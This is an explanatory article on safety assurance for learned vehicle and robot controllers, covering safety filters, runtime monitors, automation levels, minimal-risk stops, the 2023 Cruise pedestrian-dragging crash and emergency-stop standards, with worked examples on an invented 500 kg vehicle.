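# Safety assurance for learned robot and vehicle controllers: human takeover, emergency stops, runtime safeguards and closed-track testing

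## Learned controllers and the safeguards placed around them

A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into steering, speed or motor commands. Its designers choose the network's shape and a training procedure instead of writing driving rules. The procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its commands score well. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, survey robots that work this way, from gripping arms to four-legged walkers. Engineers use the same approach to steer cars.

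Nobody can yet completely verify a learned policy before it moves a heavy machine among people. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend assuring the whole system instead of trying to make the model itself the trusted part. In practice, this means surrounding the policy with safeguards that engineers can check. A supervisor watches the policy work and is responsible for stepping in when it errs; a supervisor seated in the vehicle is called a safety driver. The machine also has an emergency stop and software that can override the policy. Trials begin on a closed track, a test area without public access where the team controls the layout, the speed and the other road users.

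### The illustrative vehicle

The worked examples all use one invented vehicle, a 500 kg electric model whose policy sets steering and speed from a single camera. Its brakes act 0.2 s after a stop command (the machine delay) and then slow it at 5 m/s². It runs at 10 km/h on a 250 m private road and later at 30 km/h on a campus road.

The vehicle's stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance, or v × 0.2 s + v²/(2 × 5 m/s²). This is 1.3 m at 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) and 8.6 m at 30 km/h. These distances exclude human reaction time. Tripling the speed multiplies both the braking distance and the kinetic energy by nine, with the energy rising from about 1.9 kJ to about 17 kJ.

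### Learning by imitation and by reward

Imitation learning starts from recordings of a competent driver. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each training example pairs the camera's view with the driver's next action. Training adjusts the policy's weights to make the driver's action more probable. Gao and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as the average of −log π(a | h, g) over the demonstrations, where a is the driver's action, h the history of observations, g the task, and π the probability under the policy. If the policy gave the driver's actual steering choice a probability of one half, the penalty on that example would be 0.7; at one in a hundred it would be 4.6. The formula has no term for lanes, kerbs or people, so the policy learns how to respond to them only from the driver's habits, including bad ones.

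In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a score instead of a recorded driver's actions. The policy acts, the surroundings respond, and a reward function assigns each step a number r. Training raises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the illustrative vehicle, the reward might be the distance covered before the safety driver has to step in. The British company Wayve used roughly this approach to teach a real car to follow a lane in 2018.

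Gao and colleagues point out that a reward doesn't protect against conditions that nobody measures. A controller rewarded only for distance travelled, for example, gets no penalty for passing a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare. Learning by trial also requires errors, and developers must decide whether these happen in simulation or on real hardware. Errors in simulation do no physical damage, but the simulated physics is approximate. Gao and colleagues report one cabinet-handling task in which training on an exact digital copy of the scene gave 100% success in simulation and 25% on the real robot. Errors on real hardware can cause harm, so exploration there needs human oversight and physical safeguards from the first run. Many teams train a controller on demonstrations first, then refine it with rewards.

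### Why inspection and ordinary testing fall short

A trained policy is a long list of numerical weights. No single weight stands for "brake for pedestrians", so an inspector cannot look the rule up. Formal verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a system has some property, is also difficult. Zheng and colleagues note that proofs scale badly to large networks and that someone must first state the property exactly. "Maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the environment. A proof can also be valid but rely on an inaccurate model of the scene. If the perception stage misses a pedestrian, every later step may be formally correct and the vehicle could still hit the pedestrian.

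Learned controllers also have a timing problem that does not come from the network's weights. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) treat neural networks as untrustworthy from the outset, partly because the graphics processors that run them shorten the average response time but make individual delays vary widely. At 30 km/h, the example vehicle travels another 0.8 m for each extra tenth of a second of delay.

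Test driving on the private road provides less evidence than the distance suggests, because a hundred kilometres is 400 passes of the same kerbs. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the inputs a policy had in training and those it gets in operation. Low sun, a wet surface or an object absent from the training data can cause it. An ordinary driving network returns a steering angle for any image, familiar or not, so the result can be a silent failure, a controller error with no warning or takeover request.

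The policy's own mistakes also cause distribution shift. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this covariate shift and describes how a small deviation leads to a less familiar state, where the policy is less accurate and so deviates further. For example, a heading error of one degree at 10 km/h moves the vehicle sideways by about 5 cm every second. A human driver corrects this almost at once, so the recordings contain few images taken from a metre off the line, and a cloned policy that drifts that far has little or nothing to copy.

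Suppose the policy makes ten decisions a second and errs on one familiar image in 10,000. The 250 m run at 10 km/h takes 90 s, or 900 decisions. If the vehicle returns to the line after each error, errors average 0.09 per run. In the worst case, every image after the first error is unfamiliar and every later decision is wrong, and the average rises to about 0.0001 × 900²/2, or roughly 40. The chance that a run contains any error is a little under 9% in both cases. Real policies recover from some errors, so their averages fall somewhere between the two figures, but the error rate on recorded data isn't enough to determine where.

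Gao and colleagues warn that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is driving. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, make a similar point about systems that plan with a learned prediction of their surroundings. In their hypothetical case, which can arise even when predictions are good on average, a robot's internal state loses the position of a hidden obstacle. The planner then selects a path that is wrongly predicted to be clear, and too little time remains to stop.

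One standard remedy is data aggregation, or DAgger. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, the team runs the learned policy, asks an expert for the correct action in the states the policy actually reached, adds those examples to the data and retrains. This reduces the mismatch but, like every other improvement, produces new weights. Gao and colleagues say that candidate weights require validation before release, and they treat retaining earlier skills during adaptation as an open problem. With ordinary software, an engineer can compare two versions line by line and focus retesting on what changed. Two sets of weights may differ nearly everywhere, and comparing them gives little indication of which manoeuvres changed. If the team retrains the illustrative vehicle to handle a shaded bend, its old results on the straight become weak evidence of how it now drives there.

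### The control loop and where each safeguard acts

The policy uses a camera image to propose a steering angle and speed, which low-level controllers convert into wheel angle, motor torque and brake force. The vehicle's movement then partly determines what the next image shows. Each safeguard acts at some point in this loop, and its position largely determines which errors it can catch.

The safety filter sits directly behind the policy and changes a proposed action as little as needed to keep the vehicle in the acceptable states, also called the safe set. These are the states in which no harm is occurring and from which harm can still be avoided. If the policy proposes accelerating to 30 km/h with a closed gate 8 m ahead, the filter leaves the steering unchanged and limits the speed. A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute from a discrete model and a formal rule. It blocks or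 replaces actions that could lead to a violation of that rule.

The runtime monitor runs alongside the learned controller and checks whether the controller or its surroundings have left the conditions that the designers assumed to be safe. It issues no steering commands. If a check fails, control passes to a backup controller, a simpler, verified program that may do no more than brake in a straight line. Engineers call this combination of learned controller, monitor and backup the Simplex architecture. Zheng and colleagues see its merit in separating the learned controller's capability from its authority. The controller can be as capable as its designers like, but its commands reach the wheels only while the monitored conditions hold.

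The supervisor is independent of the software and sees the road directly, so a dirty camera lens does not affect their view. A takeover is the moment when control passes from the learned controller to the supervisor. The supervisor's main limitation is time. The time budget runs from the first sign that a takeover is needed to the last moment when it can still prevent harm. If an obstacle appears 15 m ahead of the illustrative vehicle and only braking can prevent a collision, the budget is 4.9 s at 10 km/h and 0.8 s at 30 km/h.

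The emergency stop is the last safeguard in the chain and acts on the drive power and the brakes. A person triggers it by hand, and it halts hazardous motion independently of the learned controller, so a frozen computer cannot block it. It cannot steer around obstacles, and it depends on someone noticing the danger.

Safeguards that share a part can fail together. If the monitor and filter on the illustrative vehicle use the same camera as the policy, all three will miss a pedestrian hidden by glare. Wang and colleagues call this risk common-mode failure when prediction and action share representations and data. One cheap distance sensor would probably add more protection here than another check on the same image.

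### Which automation levels rely on a person

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It sorts driving features by how they divide the work between the human and the system, and partly by their operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of place, speed, weather and traffic in which the system is meant to work. The fallback is the response to a failure or to leaving the ODD.

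| Level | Name | Who drives | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver, with steering or speed automated | Driver |
| 2 | Partial | Driver supervises automated steering and speed | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional | System, within its ODD | A user who must be ready to respond |
| 4 | High | System, within its ODD | System |
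| 5 | Full | System, with no ODD limit | System |

Under the ISO edition of the same standard, reproduced in part in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a Level 3 system is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the user to intervene. This does not help when the system has a failure it does not detect, because it then makes no request. A Level 4 or 5 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC) by itself. An MRC is a stable, usually stopped, condition for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip, and the manoeuvre intended to reach it is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Stopping in the lane or pulling onto the shoulder may qualify.

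SAE International's levels of driving automation describe the role each party is designed to play, regardless of what it actually does. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control therefore still counts as the driver. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment. The levels apply only on roads open to the public, including those on private campuses with public access. They therefore cover the illustrative vehicle on its campus road if the public may enter, but not on its closed private road. In both places, the safety driver's work resembles that of a Level 2 driver, who must watch constantly rather than wait for a request to take over.

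In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, they make a similar distinction between features that need a fallback user and features that do not. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must support their claims with simulation, track testing and real-world trials and keep monitoring the vehicles after deployment. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that rely more on safety management, in-service monitoring and the safety case than on pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated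 environment.

### The order of the work

No single test is decisive, so a team has to build its evidence in stages. It first defines the acceptable states and the condition in which the vehicle should stop, because those definitions determine when the later safeguards trigger. The emergency stop has to work before the policy moves the vehicle. A safety driver is then in the seat for the early runs, and the takeovers and stops from those runs become training data. The same runs also help set thresholds for the automatic layers (monitor, backup controller, safety filter). Zheng and colleagues note that these thresholds often have to come from observed failures because the formal model cannot supply them.

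The team then runs planned trials of the assembled vehicle on the closed track, and must work out how much of a result at 10 km/h on 250 m of private road applies at 30 km/h on a campus road. The safety case sets out that reasoning so that others can challenge it. The last step is to remove the safety driver from the vehicle. Remote assistance may remain, in which people elsewhere give advice or permission while the vehicle drives itself. The team keeps collecting evidence for as long as the vehicle runs.

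## Defining the acceptable states and the condition to stop in

A team can judge whether a controller stayed within acceptable limits only if it wrote those limits down beforehand. Teams usually start with the ODD, which limits place, speed, weather and traffic. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that an ODD can also specify the time of day and the road features that must be present.

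Each condition needs a measurable limit and a person or sensor that will notice when the vehicle passes it. "Good weather", for example, has neither. For the example vehicle on its private road, the ODD might specify the marked 250 m, a maximum of 10 km/h, daylight, a dry surface, a closed gate and nobody on the road except team members. The campus version has a limit of 30 km/h and must allow for pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars.

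"Dry" belongs on the list because the braking figure of 5 m/s² depends on it. If a wet surface reduced braking to 3 m/s², the stopping distance at 30 km/h would grow from 8.6 m to 13.2 m. The team could exclude wet roads or write a narrower ODD for them. Kröger and Brettin mention similar proposals for vehicles to keep driving in freezing conditions, but more slowly. A wet-road limit of 23 km/h would bring the example vehicle's stopping distance below 8.6 m.

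### Harmful, doomed and acceptable states

An ODD describes the surroundings, but a vehicle can be well inside its ODD and still be about to hit something. So the team must also describe the vehicle's state, meaning the quantities that determine what can happen next. For a vehicle driving straight towards an obstacle, the gap d and the speed v are enough.

Harm is occurring if d has reached zero and the vehicle is still moving. In some other states the vehicle has touched nothing, but no available action can prevent a collision. If the illustrative vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h with an obstacle 8 m ahead and can only brake, it will hit the obstacle at about 9 km/h. A monitor that checks only for contact would classify this state as safe. The acceptable states are those in which at least one safe course of action remains.

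In symbols, let C be the set of states in which no harm is occurring, and let f(x, u) be the state that follows when the vehicle takes action u in state x. A subset S of C is viable if:

for every x in S, there is an action u such that f(x, u) is also in S.

The same condition then holds at each later state, so the vehicle can stay in S indefinitely. Mathematicians call the largest such set the viability kernel of C. Any state in C but outside the kernel leads to harm whatever the vehicle does.

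A set S is invariant under a policy π if f(x, π(x)) is in S for every x in S. Viability requires only that each state in S has some action that keeps the next state in S, while invariance requires the controller in use to choose such an action. Engineers usually can't prove invariance for a learned policy, but they often can for a simple braking program. If slopes or other road users also affect the next state, the chosen action has to keep that state in S under every such influence that the team considers possible.

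### Deriving the stopping condition

Suppose that braking is the only way out. Subtracting the stopping distance from the gap, with τ for the machine delay and b for the braking rate, leaves:

h(d, v) = d − vτ − v²/(2b)

The state is acceptable if h ≥ 0. The example vehicle needs 1.3 m to stop from 10 km/h and 8.6 m from 30 km/h, so with an obstacle 15 m ahead, h is 13.7 m at 10 km/h and 6.4 m at 30 km/h. Dividing h by the speed v gives the time budgets of 4.9 s and 0.8 s quoted earlier.

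Braking keeps the vehicle in this set. Once the stop command is sent, let τ be the remaining delay. Then d shrinks at the same rate as vτ during the delay and at the same rate as v²/(2b) during braking. So h stays constant, and a vehicle that starts to brake with h at 0.5 m stops half a metre short of the obstacle. Safety filters rely on functions of this type, called control barrier functions.

The formula needs some corrections in real use. If the software checks h ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another 0.8 m at 30 km/h before the next check, so it has to brake while h is still at least that large. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 2.8 m in the 1.9 s that the vehicle takes to stop from 30 km/h, so the team should measure d to the nearest point that the pedestrian could reach in that time. The formula is cautious in one respect, because it ignores swerving.

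The formula also omits the risks of stopping. At zero speed h equals d, so a stationary vehicle always passes the test, even if a lorry is approaching from behind or an ambulance needs the lane.

### What the standards mean by minimal risk

The standards use the terms "minimal risk condition" and "minimal risk manoeuvre" to describe the end of an interrupted trip. The definitions guarantee less safety than the names suggest. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that SAE International's definition amounts to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the SAE document excludes safety from its scope. Kröger and Brettin treat the condition as the least risky state available at the time, which may still be unacceptably risky.

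*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) uses a stricter meaning of the manoeuvre, under which a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed one, even if it happens to end up in a minimal risk condition. The illustrative vehicle would not meet this requirement if its camera failed and it simply braked in a straight line.

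The draft of the new United Nations rules has moved to the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the draft's tables. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. The vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and the proposal's examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

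SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying the guidance so that a system leaving its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on incident reporting, points out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping location or require manufacturers to report a stop in one. A manufacturer's vehicles could therefore repeatedly stop in unsafe places without this appearing in its mandatory reports. A development team needs its own definition of an unsafe stopping location until regulators provide one.

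### When a stopped vehicle causes harm

The most direct danger of stopping is a collision from behind. In a crash analysis released by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent estimates that most drivers respond within 1.5 s to an obvious hazard straight ahead, but need 2 to 3 s for an unexpected one at night. With braking at 5 m/s², a driver following at 30 km/h needs about 19 m to stop in the first case and up to 32 m in the second. At 100 km/h, the driver needs about 119 m and up to 160 m. A stop just beyond a blind bend may therefore be tolerable at the low speeds of a campus but deadly at motorway speeds.

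A stationary vehicle can also harm people without touching them. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents from news reports, public hearings and city records. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. A shared fault that stops that many cars together can close a neighbourhood. During a power outage, robotaxis stopped where they were and human drivers had to swerve around them. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a mass shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. It blocked an ambulance crew until first responders steered it out of the way.

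Tandon and colleagues sort their 11 table entries by whether the weakness lay in perception, planning or control. They assign the Austin case to perception and planning, and the North Beach stall to control. Cars that pulled over in a storm as designed, but partly blocked traffic and a ramp, count as a planning failure. This helps an engineer decide where to look, although seven of the 11 entries fall under two headings.

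The table is weaker as evidence against stopping. In four entries, the problem was caused by a vehicle moving. One drove away from police during a stop, another crept forward after an officer had pulled it over, and others drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. The fourth entry is the Cruise crash described below. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and incident reporting is inconsistent. They also have no count of the stops that prevented a crash, so the table can't show how often stopping does more harm than good.

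### Stopping by default or following directions

The argument for stopping by default is that it requires the least of a vehicle that is already impaired. A car with a failed camera cannot compare alternatives well, and every metre it travels adds to the chance of a collision. Stopping removes its kinetic energy, and a team can analyse the manoeuvre in advance with a formula as short as h. Tandon and colleagues accept that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash, and that a vehicle with a mechanical fault or weather-degraded sensors should stop as soon as possible.

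Tandon and colleagues object to relying on stopping alone. Police officers, road workers and firefighters routinely overrule signs and signals, and a human driver who is blocking an ambulance will move when told to. The researchers want vehicles to recognise this authority, understand gestures and spoken instructions, and accept guidance from remote staff.

Gesture recognition is promising but limited. Tandon and colleagues cite one system that understood traffic controllers almost 97% of the time and took about 0.625 s to decide. A vehicle at 30 km/h travels 5.2 m in that time. Researchers tested the system under controlled conditions with a standard set of gestures, and it is unclear how well it performs in smoke or when something blocks its view. An error rate of 3% would be alarming if a misread gesture could send the vehicle towards the person making it. Tandon and colleagues therefore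 want the software to estimate how confident it is about what a gesture means and whether the person making it has the authority to do so.

The two positions are compatible if human directions can only select among actions that keep the vehicle in the acceptable states. An officer could then wave the example vehicle out of an ambulance's path at walking pace, but could not override the requirement that h ≥ 0 for a person ahead. This still depends on the vehicle detecting that person, which the Cruise car failed to do.

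### The Cruise pull-over of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and hired Exponent to find the technical causes.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only by starting to brake at least 0.78 s before contact. At that moment she had just landed in its lane, and the car was 6.55 m from the point of impact, travelling at 29.6 km/h. With the illustrative vehicle's brakes, h would have been −1.9 m. The robotaxi sent its brake command 0.25 s before contact and hit her at about 30 km/h.

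Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, whereas Koopman argues that an immediate response would have prevented it. Both views are consistent with a margin of roughly zero when she landed. Koopman's criticism of the robotaxi's behaviour in the preceding seconds is harder to answer. The robotaxi had accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing its lane, because its learned prediction model predicted that she would be clear in time. Its software also did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her. At 22 km/h and with the same 6.55 m gap, even the illustrative vehicle would have stopped with more than 1.5 m to spare.

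The robotaxi stopped 1.78 s after impact, with the pedestrian underneath, and moved off again about 0.05 s later. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, had detected only her raised leg just before the collision, and the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane rather than making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a map error marked its position as unacceptable. It dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h, stopping only when her body's resistance disturbed the wheel rotation enough to trigger a fault response. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

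When a person is under the car, d is zero, and the only speed that satisfies the stopping condition h ≥ 0 is zero. The rule would have kept the car still if the car had located her correctly. Every check on an estimated state has this limitation, which is a reason to treat d as unknown after any collision until someone has established its value.

Cruise adopted a similar remedy. According to the US road-safety regulator's *ODI Resume* (NHTSA, 2025), the company recalled 950 vehicles and stated that, with its updated software, the vehicle would have remained stationary in the same incident. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance after a detected collision. In this case remote staff connected within five seconds, but the vehicle had already begun to pull over. He suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the designers to clear the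 lane so quickly. If so, pressure to avoid blocking traffic contributed to a worse outcome.

### Moving off again

A vehicle needs separate rules for leaving a minimal risk condition, even when there has been no collision. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a vehicle might stop, including power failure, flash ice and interference by passengers. Each leaves the vehicle in a different state to resume from. EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to move off only after its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 requires human interaction before operation resumes. Kröger and Brettin find almost no further detail on resuming, particularly for a vehicle that still has a partial fault.

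Trying to improve a vehicle's position can make it worse. A remote operator may lose the connection halfway through the manoeuvre. A damaged vehicle may swerve into a faster lane and stop there. Other drivers who have adjusted to a stationary vehicle may not expect it to start moving. The operator may therefore have to choose between leaving the vehicle where it is and moving it when both are unacceptable.

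Their most useful suggestion is to use the ODD to prevent that choice. If a stretch of road has no acceptable place to stop, perhaps the vehicle should not drive there automatically, even if it can handle the driving. For the campus road, the team would survey stopping places before approving the route and exclude any stretch without one.

### Ranking the stopping places

Cruise ranked its fallback stops by how much driving ability the vehicle had left. A car with degraded performance would pull over to the side of the road. One that had partly lost its main driving system would slow gradually and avoid places such as intersections, and one that had lost it completely would stop quickly in its lane. This order makes sense, but it doesn't account for how long the vehicle will stand there or the type of road. Kröger and Brettin consider an in-lane stop on a motorway generally unsafe and the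 hard shoulder usually the least risky choice, though the difference is smaller on slower urban and rural roads.

A team can combine these considerations by estimating the total risk of each place:

R = A + λT + L

A is the risk of getting there, λ is the risk per hour of standing there, T is the expected time there in hours, and L is the risk of moving off again. The risks should include harm to others, such as a patient in a delayed ambulance. The figures below are invented scores for the example vehicle on the campus road. They leave out L, which is assumed to be equal everywhere.

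| Stopping place | A | λ | Total, 10 minutes | Total, 2 hours | Total, 2 hours, failing camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In lane | 0 | 4 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| At the kerb | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Off the road | 3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 30.2 |

For a ten-minute stop, staying in the lane has the lowest score. If recovery takes two hours, the kerb and the off-road space score much better than the lane and nearly the same as each other. The last column assumes that a failing camera makes getting to each place ten times as risky, which puts the lane first again. Real scores would be rough, but to estimate them the team has to find out how quickly its recovery crew can arrive and where ambulances need to pass.

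Some conditions should override the scores. After a collision, the vehicle stays where it is until someone has checked around and underneath it. It should never choose a place that blocks a fire station or an ambulance entrance if it can still reach another place safely. The emergency stop, however, halts the vehicle wherever it is, so every point on the route has to be tolerable as a stopping place for at least as long as the crew needs to reach the vehicle.

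## Building an emergency stop that works

The University of Illinois requires three people to be present when an autonomous test vehicle runs: an experimenter, a safety driver and a lookout standing outside. If the lookout shouts "stop" and the driver does not hear, the lookout presses one of the vehicle's emergency buttons. The button disengages the computer but, according to the university's rules, does not necessarily stop the vehicle, so the driver still has to brake.

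If the illustrative vehicle had a button of this kind, and rolling resistance alone slowed it at 0.15 m/s², it would roll 26 m from 10 km/h and about 230 m from 30 km/h. Its brakes stop it from those speeds in 1.3 m and 8.6 m. The Illinois arrangement is workable with an alert driver at the pedals, but it becomes dangerous if somebody mistakes the button for a brake.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires that a single human action start the emergency stop, which must override all other functions and halt hazardous motion without further intervention. Nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. The stop must hold until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. The standard also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other safeguards, not a substitute.

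A protective stop has a different purpose from an emergency stop, and sensors usually trigger it. In the ABB robot manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, for example, devices that detect a person's presence feed the robot's protective inputs. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit 5 similarly monitors for people and then avoids them, stops or sits down. The 2025 robot standards also provide for a normal stop, which IBF Solutions says should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. A team that plans to use its stops as training data should record which kind each one was.

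### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for its robot arms:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

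ISO 13850 allows only stop categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. *Stop Category*, a glossary page from the sensor maker wenglor, also rules out category 2 for shutdowns in dangerous situations. Category 2 leaves the motor powered, so it can move again if its controller sends the wrong command.

The current text of IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2021), combines the 2016 edition with an amendment. A seventh edition passed its committee-draft stage in February 2026. ISO began a periodic review of ISO 13850 in October 2025.

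Either permitted stop category can work for an arm bolted to the floor. ABB's category 1 stop slows the arm with its motors and cuts their power after about a second.

Stopping a car is harder, because cutting its power does not slow it much unless the loss of power also applies the brakes. It may also need steering while it slows. *Caroline* (2014) describes a driverless car, built for city streets, that could still hold its course during emergency braking. *HALO* (2025) treats its race car's emergency stop, which locks the brakes and shuts off the engine, as a risky last resort. For most faults, the car's software sets the target speed to zero and lets the car slow gradually. The illustrative vehicle should therefore have a category 1 stop that keeps the steering powered until standstill, with a backup brake that engages if the power fails.

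A drone that loses power at a height of 30 m hits the ground about 2.5 s later at 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. For a drone, the equivalent of a category 1 stop is to make a controlled landing and then switch off the motors. Cutting the motors in flight makes sense only when a fall would do less harm than continued flight.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so a category 0 stop can make it fall. If a rigid, uniform pole 1.7 m tall topples from upright, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A robot's knees would probably buckle first, but it could still hit anyone standing closer to it than its own height.

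An earlier version of Agility's humanoid robot Digit has a category 1 stop, which keeps the actuators powered until the robot has come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Such a stop was unusual. Agility's Melonee Wise, quoted by Tech Briefs (2025), said the humanoid industry lacked even a basic red-button stop.

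Keeping the power on creates another difficulty. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines it in a feasibility study of a safety chain that detects a hazard, evaluates it and commands the robot to halt standing up. A watchdog (a timer that expires when messages stop arriving) also stops the robot if communication fails. Existing standards apply directly to detection and evaluation, but no machinery standard governs how a legged robot should stop. The study tentatively compares its halt to category 1 and leaves open whether and when power is finally removed. If the power stays on, the halt fits the definition of category 2, which is not acceptable for an emergency.

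If the balancing policy at the end of that chain is learned, the emergency stop depends on the kind of component it should be independent of.

There is also no guarantee that a robot in mid-stride can stop safely at all. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the problem for a fixed fallback controller, the program that takes over when someone presses the button. For each state x, the quantity of interest is:

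p(x) = the probability that the fallback controller brings the robot from x to a safe final posture without entering a harmful state on the way.

The researchers train a neural network to estimate whether a safe stop is still available while the robot works. This adapts the idea of acceptable states to a machine that is hard to stop safely. If the robot stayed in states with a high p(x), a person could press the button without considering its posture, as ISO 13850 requires. But the estimate comes from another learned model, and if that model is overconfident, the robot could walk into a state where pressing the button makes it fall.

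ISO is drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Robotics* lists its scope as industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft covers workplaces where public access is barred or restricted, and excludes road vehicles and drones. It had reached committee consultation by mid-2026. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. The group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Stopping upright and stopping seated might then both qualify, if the manufacturer can show that the robot ends up stable.

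A robot that sits down before its power goes off has less far to fall, but its movement before then is still a risk. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and more hazardous near people than comparable wheeled machines.

### Keeping the stop independent

On a wheeled vehicle, engineers can make the emergency stop independent of the learned controller. *OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a research vehicle designed to drive among the public on a UK university campus. The experimenter rides along or walks nearby, holding a wired dead man's handle, a switch that must stay pressed for the vehicle to run. Letting go breaks the power circuit without involving any software. The motor's electromagnetic brake then engages, because it needs current to stay released. A separate software stop can shut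 the vehicle down more gently if the low-level electronics still work.

In fail-safe wiring, the machine is allowed to move only while current flows through the stop circuit, so a cut wire or loose connector has the same effect as pressing the button. If the circuit carried current only to trigger a stop, a broken wire would disable the stop without warning. Caroline's safety circuit included its roof buttons, the receiver for its remote stop and a software watchdog, so any of them could trigger the stop.

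*AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) reports that its one-fifth-scale car has no true emergency stop that disconnects actuator power, because of size, cost and power requirements. A wireless relay interrupts only the throttle signal, and the operator can take manual control. That may be enough for a model car, but a 500 kg vehicle near pedestrians needs a stop that also brakes. *ZeloS* (2025) describes two independent stop layers on a research vehicle. In the first, a watchdog triggers a safe stop if a message or a drive module fails. In the second, a certified wireless stop or a switch on the vehicle removes the drive torque. Removing torque does not by itself apply a brake, so a team copying the second layer would have to check whether the vehicle would still stop on a slope.

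An independent emergency stop can still fail, for example if a relay welds shut or a receiver stops working. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades a safety function from performance level a, the weakest, to e. The grade depends on the function's average rate of dangerous failures, meaning those that would prevent it from working. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports level d for the functions of Digit's safety controller, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

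Engineers calculate an emergency stop's dangerous failure rate from component data, the number of independent channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. Pressing the button repeatedly isn't a practical way to show that the rate is low enough. To support a rate below one per million hours with 95% confidence, a team would need about three million hours, or some 340 years, without a dangerous failure. The calculation covers the control circuit but not worn tyres or an inattentive operator.

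### Braking after a complete electrical failure

A brake that needs no electricity can still stop a vehicle too hard or in the wrong place. In *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Beyerer, Doll and colleagues describe a system they built that chooses the braking force in advance. It stores hydraulic pressure in an accumulator behind a valve, which stays closed only while a watchdog signal continues. If the electronics fail, the signal stops, the valve opens and the pressure reaches the brakes.

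A second valve sets how hard the car will brake. While the electronics work, a planning unit adjusts this valve at least every 250 ms to suit the surroundings. If the power fails, the valve stays in its last position, so the car brakes as last planned without a working computer. For example, on a motorway entry with a vehicle close behind, the planning unit can set gentle braking to reduce the risk of a rear-end collision.

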